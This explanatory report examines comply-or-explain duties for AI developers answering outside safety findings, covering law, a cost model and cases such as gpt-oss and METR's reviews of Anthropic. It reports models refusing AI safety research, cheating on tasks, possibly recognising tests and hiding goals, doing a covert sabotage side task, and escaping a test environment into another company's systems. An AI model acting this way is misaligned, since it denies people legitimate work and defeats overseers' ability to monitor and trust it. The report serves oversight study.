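# Comply-or-explain duties for AI developers answering external safety findings

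## What comply or explain means, and how it would apply to AI safety findings

Comply or explain is a rule that lets an organization depart from a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. The rule began in British company regulation in 1992. Researchers now propose something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A developer that received a safety finding from an outside body would have to publicly either accept it or explain why not.

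Outside bodies already test AI models and report their findings to developers, who act on some of them. It is unclear whether a developer would behave more safely if it had to publicly accept or rebut each finding than if it could say nothing.

### The Cadbury Report

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee on company governance under Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School, which keeps Cadbury's papers, traces the decision to the sudden failures of Coloroll and Polly Peck, two companies whose published accounts had looked healthy. While the committee was working, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed, and it emerged that Robert Maxwell had taken £440 million from his companies' pension funds. Many people expected a heavy-handed response, perhaps a law on how boards must work.

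The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) offered a voluntary code, which said that the chairman and the chief executive should normally be different people. The Stock Exchange required each listed company to state whether it complied with the code and to give reasons for any area where it did not. A company could therefore keep one person in both jobs if it explained why. If it said nothing, it broke a listing rule and risked a formal public censure. The accountants' body ICAEW notes in its *Cadbury report* guide that the code is widely seen as the first comply-or-explain code.

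The committee expected this to work better than a statute, which it argued would set a minimum standard and make boards more likely to obey the letter than the spirit. Under a code, smaller companies that could not yet meet a provision could also give their reasons instead. In the Financial Reporting Council's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a collection of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary, the lawyer Vanessa Knapp wrote that if the code had carried penalties, there would have been much more pressure to set standards low enough for most companies to meet immediately. Her argument has some force for AI safety, where good practice is still unsettled and a binding rule might fix it at whatever developers already do.

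The Cadbury Committee warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code, and it looked to financial institutions and the media to press for compliance. Anthony Hilton, a financial journalist, recalled in the Financial Reporting Council essays that the right to explain was a "bolt hole" that kept opponents from blocking the whole reform. But few companies kept using it. After two or three reporting periods, he wrote, investors lost patience, and boards that held out risked a lower share price. In the same collection, David Mayhew complained that the stigma of explaining left companies with no real choice. These are recollections from people who worked in and around the City of London, not systematic evidence. They suggest that explaining hurt companies mainly because investors could punish them for it, and it is less obvious who could do the same to an AI developer.

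### Standing codes and addressed findings

Cadbury's scheme is a code regime. Its general recommendations apply to every listed company, and each company identifies and explains its own departures from them. In a response regime, someone examines a particular body, reaches a conclusion and sends a recommendation that the body must answer. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, works this way. Its recommendations are not binding, but its "act or explain" mechanism requires the addressees to report what they have done or justify doing nothing (ESRB, 2025).

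The proposal for AI is a response regime, which changes what can go wrong. A company under a code can overlook a departure from it or describe the departure too vaguely for readers to notice, but a developer cannot plausibly overlook a written finding it has received. However, a finding may rest on one team's work over a few weeks, while a code provision draws on a good deal of shared experience. Evaluators make mistakes, so a reasoned refusal is sometimes the right answer, and it would be a bad sign if developers accepted every finding.

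A duty to answer also differs from an order because it leaves the decision with the developer, however serious the finding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts schemes put forward by OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluator cannot block a model's release under OpenAI's scheme, while the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests under Anthropic's.

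### The parts of a duty to answer

The fullest version of the AI proposal is in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research group. The paper calls for developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, a plan and timeline for doing so, and their reasons for declining the rest, followed by progress updates. Each part of this duty can fail separately.

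Comply or explain starts with a finding, which is a conclusion about a specific model, safeguard or practice reached by someone outside the developer. A recommendation is the action that person or group asks for in response. A developer may accept the finding but not the recommendation. For example, it may agree that its monitoring misses some activity but prefer a different fix.

Findings about AI come mainly from evaluators and safety institutes. Evaluators, such as METR, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI. The AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Some evaluators are now embedded, which means they have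 employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR was the first to try this, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

Most of this access is voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Developers have therefore often influenced which findings exist before a duty to answer them applies.

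Findings are addressed to the company, but someone there has to be responsible for the reply. Charnock and colleagues would make the senior employee in charge of safety formally accountable, and would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They recommend that evaluators report at least quarterly, but set no deadline for the developer's reply. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting test results, would have developers publish their own timelines for answering challenges to their claims. That is better than no timeline, but it lets slow developers set long deadlines for themselves.

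The developer can answer by accepting the finding, accepting it in part, or rejecting it with reasons. Charnock and colleagues at one point ask for an explanation when a developer declines "key" recommendations, but in their final list they ask for reasons for declining any recommendation. Under the narrower wording, somebody must decide which recommendations are key, and the developer would have an obvious interest in the result. Any version of the duty also invites boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would fit any company or finding and so explains nothing.

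Outsiders can read a developer's reasons only if they are published. When OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models in 2025, it told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined others, according to METR (2025). Its public model card indicated that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the addressee says it accepts, was 53%. An outsider who knows only that figure cannot judge the other eight decisions. Redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, usually at the developer's request, can also hide the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues would allow redaction only for sensitive information and would have the evaluator state whether the cuts affect its conclusions. Even the ESRB decides case by case whether to make a recommendation public, although its *Recommendations* page notes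 that disclosure can help to foster compliance.

In grading, someone other than the addressee publishes a judgement of whether an answer is adequate. The Bank of Slovenia's *Macroprudential oversight in the EU* reproduces the ESRB's scale, which runs from "fully compliant" to "non-compliant" and has two further grades for bodies that did nothing: "inaction sufficiently explained" and "inaction insufficiently explained". The first of these counts as a positive grade, and without it explaining would not be an acceptable alternative to complying.

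The last step is to follow up on whether recommendations were carried out. The implementation rate is the share that a specified party judges to have been carried out, and it can fall well below the acceptance rate if nobody checks. An evaluator with continuous access could check this, and could also test whether a fix still works after the developer changes its systems. Without follow-up, a duty can become box-ticking, where the addressee meets the formal requirements without making the intended change.

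### A model of the developer's choice

Economists' simple account of why people obey rules goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*. As Stigler (1974) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, deterrence is, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine therefore deters as much as a certain fine of $100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a firm that must safeguard personal data. In its illustrative example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while the penalty and reputational loss total 3.5 billion, so the firm complies if the joint chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds about 3%. With penalties that large, whether the firm complies depends on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches.

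The same reasoning fits a developer with a safety finding on its desk. Let *c* be the net cost of the fix: engineering time, delay and lost performance, less whatever the developer itself gains from having the problem gone. Let *p* be the chance that someone punishes it for leaving the problem alone, and *S* the size of that punishment. Since a developer that ignores a recommendation has often broken no law, *S* may consist of lost customers, bad press or tougher regulation later. Where silence is free, the developer fixes the problem if

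*c* < *pS*.

Under a duty to answer, a developer that does not want to fix the problem has to write a defensible rejection, at cost *w*. Publication may also raise the chance of punishment from *p* to some higher figure *q*, because more people can now notice a weak excuse. The developer fixes the problem if

*c* < *w* + *qS*.

Suppose, for illustration, that punishment would cost a developer $10 million and has a 2% chance of happening if the developer stays silent. The developer then makes any fix with a net cost below $200,000. If a defensible rejection costs $100,000 to write and publication raises the chance of punishment to 5%, the developer makes any fix with a net cost below $600,000.

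| Invented finding | Net cost of the fix | If silence is free | Under a duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes its safety logs too early | $50,000 | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| A monitor misses some of what AI agents do | $400,000 | Ignores it | Fixes it |
| The next release should wait for more tests | $20 million | Ignores it | Rejects it, with reasons |

Only the middle case changes. The developer would have repaired the logs anyway, much as Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR finding it, with no public duty to do so. The developer still wouldn't delay the release, because even certain punishment would cost only half as much as the delay. At a 5% chance, the punishment would have to be nearly $400 million to change that decision. A duty to answer should therefore prompt developers to make cheap fixes they have neglected, but not expensive ones.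 That is a benefit, but danger enters the formula only so far as it affects the developer's own costs, and the expensive fix may matter most for safety.

In practice, the developer has a third option, which is to accept the recommendation and then do nothing. Suppose an acceptance costs $10,000 to write and the chance of punishment for the broken promise is 3%. The expected cost of this option is then $310,000. That is less than the $400,000 repair of the monitor and much less than an honest rejection, so the developer would promise the repair and not make it. If follow-up checks raised the chance of punishment to 8%, the expected cost would rise to $810,000, and the developer would make the repair.

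The model also assumes that a weak rejection hurts a developer more than a sound one, which is true only if readers can tell the two apart. American courts have struggled with this for decades, because they review technical regulations by asking whether the agency has explained itself well enough. In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, Stephenson (2006) reports the critics' view that agency staff can usually write a plausible rationale for a decision the agency has already made, and that judges lack the expertise to see through it. He accepts both points for the sake of argument but still finds explanations useful. If a thorough explanation takes a lot of resources, an agency will produce one only when it values the rule highly, and if the court and agency tend to want the same things, that gives the court a reason to uphold the rule.

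Only part of this carries over to AI. A developer that puts substantial resources into rejecting a finding does show that the fix would be a burden to it. But its interests and the public's may diverge on such fixes, so those resources are weak evidence that the refusal is safe. The signal also depends on polish, detail and length being hard to produce, and language models have made all three easy.

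Where explanations still take a lot of effort, they can displace useful work. Stephenson recounts how a federal appeals court in 1992 struck down exposure limits for 428 workplace air contaminants because the safety agency had not explained the risk of each one. The court conceded that the agency lacked the resources to do so. A duty to answer every minor finding at length could tie up the staff who would otherwise make the repairs.

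Several results would count against the model. Developers under a duty might still leave cheap, neglected fixes undone. They might also carry out costly recommendations about as often as cheap ones, in which case professional pride or embarrassment, which the model leaves out, would be influencing them. If public answers led to no more repairs than private ones, the rise from *p* to *q* that the model assumes would not exist. To test any of this, somebody has to estimate the cost of each fix before the developer replies. Otherwise a defender of the model can explain away every expensive repair by supposing that the developer gained something from it.

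The model also assumes a steady supply of findings, which may be its weakest assumption while access stays voluntary. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to host evaluators who can take serious concerns to a government. A duty to answer in public could have a similar but milder effect. A developer that let in fewer evaluators would have fewer findings to answer, and might still show a high acceptance rate.

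## What AI developers must now do with outside findings

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws and codes gives developers a general duty to answer outside safety findings. Some require developers to let outsiders test their models or audit their practices, and others require developers to publish something about the results. The European Commission has the clearest power to demand a reply, but it decides case by case whether to use that power and does not have to publish what it receives.

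The EU has a binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises both. In the US, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover "frontier" models, the most capable ones. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

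| Rule | Who produces findings | Who sees them | Is a reply due? | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Outside evaluators; the AI Office | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Only if the Commission asks, by a date it sets | A possible fine, if the Commission asked |
| California SB 53 | Any evaluator the developer chooses to use | The public, through the developer's summary | No | Nothing |
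| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Any evaluator the developer chooses to use | The public, through the developer's summary | No | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | State officials and the public, with redactions | No | Nothing, but the breach itself can bring a fine |
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | A committee of the company's board | No public reply; the board should see that problems are fixed | Nothing |
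| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, by agreement with the developer | The developer, and the public if the institute publishes | No | Nothing |

### Who has to be tested

The EU's Code has the strongest testing rule now in effect. Its Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can do without an outside evaluator only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In either case, the signatory must justify the exception in its model report to the AI Office.

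That is a small comply-or-explain rule, but the signatory only has to explain why nobody from outside tested the model. If somebody did, the Code calls for the evaluator's report, where one is available and confidentiality permits, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead with the model, including whether outside input informed the decision. A signatory could probably cover the outside input in a sentence or two, without responding to each finding. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. It still has to follow the AI Act but can show compliance another way.

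Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's bill originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept its audit requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and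 may restrict note-taking.

The auditor has a narrower job than an evaluator. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's own requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. If a developer commits in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor would have to report a skipped test but would not have to report that the test was too easy. The auditor's recommendations concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so a developer with a vague framework may have few recommendations to answer. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which gives a determined auditor some room to go further.

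The White House Accord would bring in auditors sooner but gives far less detail about what they do. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have internal controls on their models and an internal team that checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports. The companies already did several of these things when they signed, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

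The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired in the last week of December will therefore have very little to report at a January meeting.

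The Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter rules on who can audit. Her point still matters for a duty to answer, because a company that picks a lenient auditor and a narrow scope will receive few findings that are hard to answer.

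The British government set up the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without legislation. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It therefore appears to have no legal power to make a company submit to testing or reply to the findings. A developer that objected to the institute's questions could presumably stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason not to press too hard.

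### Who sees the findings

Illinois goes furthest towards making findings public. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with a high-level summary of the findings and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

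State officials get the redacted version too. The Act does not require the auditor to say whether the redactions affect its conclusions, a safeguard that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded evaluators. A reader in 2028 may know that a developer removed two pages about cybersecurity, but not whether those pages contained the worst finding in the report.

Publication might change what developers do even if they never reply. An Illinois audit report shows the finding to customers, journalists and officials, which could raise the chance of punishment much as a public answer would. If publication alone gets neglected problems fixed, a duty to answer will add less. Nobody can check this until the first reports appear.

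Readers in California and New York will learn less. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much third-party evaluators were involved. Because the developer writes the summary, it could apparently report that an evaluator spent two weeks testing the model without listing what the evaluator recommended. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

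In the EU, evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's model report, and the Code says that passing on a report does not imply the company's endorsement. This sensibly protects evaluators and companies that disagree, but it also lets a signatory hand over a critical report without taking a position on it. The public gets a summary of the model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

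Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and neither Mascellino nor Deutscher mentions any duty to publish it. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problems the report identifies. On paper that is stricter than comply or explain, because it leaves no obvious place for a reasoned refusal. If an auditor is wrong, the committee will have to either order a pointless repair or quietly treat the matter as closed, and outsiders will not be able to tell a justified refusal from neglect.

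### Who has to reply

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. So if an evaluator found that a company's safeguards were easy to bypass, the AI Office could ask the company what it had done in response. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

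Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Before requiring anything, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. These powers are much more threatening to a developer than a duty to publish reasons.

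However, all of this depends on the Commission deciding to act. An evaluator that sends a developer ten recommendations does not trigger a deadline for the developer to respond. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but the Commission may still choose not to use its powers. The Act's confidentiality rules also protect much of what companies submit, so an evaluator whose findings prompted a request might never learn how the company answered.

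American state law requires replies or explanations in a few related situations. In Illinois, a large developer must let employees who work on critical safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously, and it must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation and what it has done. If it materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to give the auditor similar replies or explanations.

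One phrase in the Illinois Act looks like comply or explain. Where a developer has materially departed from the requirements, the audit report must include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". But the auditor has to write this explanation. The developer will presumably supply its reasons during the audit, and the auditor can rephrase or question them. The resulting explanations might be franker than the developer's own, though they would cover past departures from the law and not what the developer intends to do about the auditor's recommendations.

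A developer that publishes the report on time can ignore every recommendation without breaking a rule. Illinois can still fine it for the underlying conduct if that conduct violates the developer's own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. By comparison, the highest EU fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

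The Illinois Act also makes silence legally safer than a careless answer. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could discourage developers from accepting a recommendation and then doing nothing, because a public promise to repair a monitor might count as misleading if the company never meant to keep it. But a company that says nothing avoids this risk, so a cautious lawyer may well advise it to publish the audit without comment, which a duty to answer would prevent.

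New York could move towards such a duty without passing another law. MultiState reports that the state's Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". That wording might cover a developer's replies to its evaluators, although a court could read it more narrowly.

### What developers have promised

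The largest developers mention outside evaluators cautiously in their safety frameworks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the company's staff test its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, with outsiders doing so "as appropriate". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on independent evaluations "when available and feasible", and in its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says it uses external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". These passages let the developer decide whether an outsider tests a model at all, and they contain no promise that the outsider will get a reply.

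Embedded evaluators are a more substantial commitment. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

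Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed by promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which is much weaker than a commitment. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

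Amodei thinks voluntary steps like this can spread. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise fits this account, but it also came soon after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, which would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway. If Amodei is right, one developer that regularly published good answers to its evaluators might persuade others to do the same. But this would presumably work best for practices that recruits can easily see and compare, and written replies to technical findings may not be among them.

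The two commitments are mainly about access. Access should produce better findings, and employees may find it awkward to ignore an evaluator who shares their office. But a company can give an evaluator the same access as its staff and still leave their recommendations unanswered. Amodei also proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace of development. A duty to answer findings is not one of the five, though it could fit under auditing. He describes the White House Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. That seems generous, since an auditor could check a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

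A developer could bind itself more tightly by putting the promise in its safety framework. If the framework committed the company to publishing a reasoned answer to every outside finding within 60 days, failing to do so could bring a fine under California's law today, and under Illinois's from 2028, because both penalize large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The company could later delete the promise, but would have to publish its justification. These penalties also give developers a reason to avoid precise promises, because a missed 60-day deadline is much easier to prove than a breach of a commitment to use outside evaluators "as appropriate".

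## How AI developers have answered outside findings so far

Developers have answered some outside findings without being required to. OpenAI gave the fullest published answer in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, so it could see how the company responded to criticism. These cases provide a baseline, since a duty to answer helps only if it adds to what developers already do.

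### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and OpenAI cannot recall one or add safeguards after release. Before releasing gpt-oss, it therefore needed to know what an attacker could turn the model into. Its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology and hacking tasks. They then tested whether it reached the level of danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls "High" and concluded that it did not.

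According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, non-public details of the training data and a one-hour question session. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as high urgency.

OpenAI published its reasons for declining the three urgent recommendations but not the other eight. Those eight probably all came from METR, which judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed every urgent request METR made. OpenAI had already given METR its reasons in private, so publishing them would have required little more than a check for sensitive details.

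Some of the changes were substantial. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added training data closer to the test, made by having o3 insert errors into biology procedures, and built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online.

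OpenAI also answered a finding with new evidence. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better on biosecurity tasks than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. This suggested that the release might give attackers something new. OpenAI ran its own tests and replied that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had since become competitive with gpt-oss-120b. On at least one of the tests, OpenAI's model had web browsing and extra training that the other models lacked, which made it harder for OpenAI to show that they were competitive. Although OpenAI ran the tests itself, its reply is roughly what a good public answer would look like, because a reader can see the finding, the evidence against it and the company's conclusion.

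METR later published its own tally of what OpenAI had done with its 17 recommendations.

| Kind of recommendation | Made by METR | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 47% of the recommendations, while OpenAI's own count of 9 gives an acceptance rate of 53%. The difference most likely comes from a request for clear risk thresholds, which METR classed as only partly addressed. METR was more generous about its request for plots of how the model's biology and hacking scores rose with more computing time, which it counted as implemented even though OpenAI supplied them for only one test.

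OpenAI's and METR's counts do not quite match. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5. METR marked 6 of its own as urgent, so even if all 5 of the others were urgent, the total would be 11, but OpenAI counted 12. The two organisations must have divided or labelled at least one item differently. The difference hardly matters here, but a company that wanted a better score could split the recommendations it accepted and merge the ones it refused, so a duty to answer would need an agreed, numbered list from the evaluator.

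A bigger problem with the 53% is that OpenAI had limited what reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models at all. OpenAI declined about half of a list from which it had already excluded the more demanding items. The case cannot show whether a developer would delay a release or make a costly repair because an outsider asked, which is where the cost model would predict a refusal.

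### The request for clear thresholds

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classing a model as High, and a justification for them. Without these, a reader of the model card cannot tell how close gpt-oss came. All the models compared, including the retrained one, beat a strong expert score of 63% on one biology quiz but fell short of the 80% that experts reached by consensus. On the new laboratory test, they all scored below 36.4%, the expert score that OpenAI used as an "indicative threshold". The card does not explain how many such scores a model has to beat, or which ones, to be classed as High.

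OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. It also said it used ProtocolQA because the test measured an ability to detect errors that its other tests missed. This answered part of the request but did not give the criteria asked for.

After OpenAI published its paper, METR raised the matter again. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, meaning it had set them before running the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. METR classed the recommendation as partially addressed and said it hoped OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future.

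OpenAI's second answer was more informative than its first, and OpenAI gave it only because METR asked twice. The first answer, which cited a "holistic process", would have satisfied a simple duty to reply. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the numbers private, but METR does not report one. This recommendation also has the most lasting consequences, because thresholds apply to every later model, while a corrected test mostly affects the models tested with it. OpenAI responded best to requests to improve a particular experiment and worst to the one that would have let outsiders check its decisions.

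### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's findings about these reports mostly concern whether the evidence supports that argument. Anthropic can respond by rewriting a passage, sharing more evidence or running new tests, and these take very different amounts of work.

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage human work in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Six days later Anthropic sent a revised report. METR then published two editions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one for each version of the report, so outsiders can compare them.

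In the second edition, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR objected that such goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, and METR wanted claims that a test could prove wrong.

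METR's most important doubts remained after the revision. It was still "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It suspected that the model could recognize artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had checked the two models differently.

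Most of the issues that went away were about wording or reasoning, while several that remained would have needed new experiments. This fits the cost model, but six days was also too short to run and write up a serious set of experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. The March version includes no such changes, and Anthropic may have refused to make them or barely started. If developers had to answer and give a date for follow-up, readers could more easily tell which.

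At least one easy request also went unmet. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had stated this assumption in its 2025 pilot report, which METR (2025) also reviewed. Restoring it would have taken one sentence, but METR still listed its absence as a significant issue in March. Anthropic does not control how many Claude licences its rivals buy, so it may not have wanted its safety case to depend on that.

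Anthropic settled other points privately. It had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had done worryingly well. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

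Another private answer concerned earlier Claude models, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute encountered these refusals especially often in its tests. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR objected that the company had not investigated the cause of the improvement, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained it in correspondence. The public can see that the problem shrank between models, but not how long the fix took or whether the institute's tests prompted it. Anthropic took no more than 24 hours to close the monitoring gap that METR's embedded evaluator found, so the speed of a fix probably depends a lot on whether it requires changing the model itself.

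### A miscounted survey

The next review concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

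Five of the sixteen survey respondents did not initially answer no. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model. METR's March review repeated that all five had changed their answers. When METR looked at the survey again for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

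METR classified the miscount as a significant issue. It then updated its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. The updated review would have been wrong if Anthropic had not made these changes. METR said it would publish another update if the final text differed in any way that affected its opinions.

The survey was still flawed after the count was corrected. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions well, because it had found in its own experiments that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. And it pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

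METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. By then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science, and METR had its own test results. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. The additional evidence made the weakness of Anthropic's evidence less dangerous. But a record of public use is evidence only about the model that was used, and it would not have been available to support the same argument before release.

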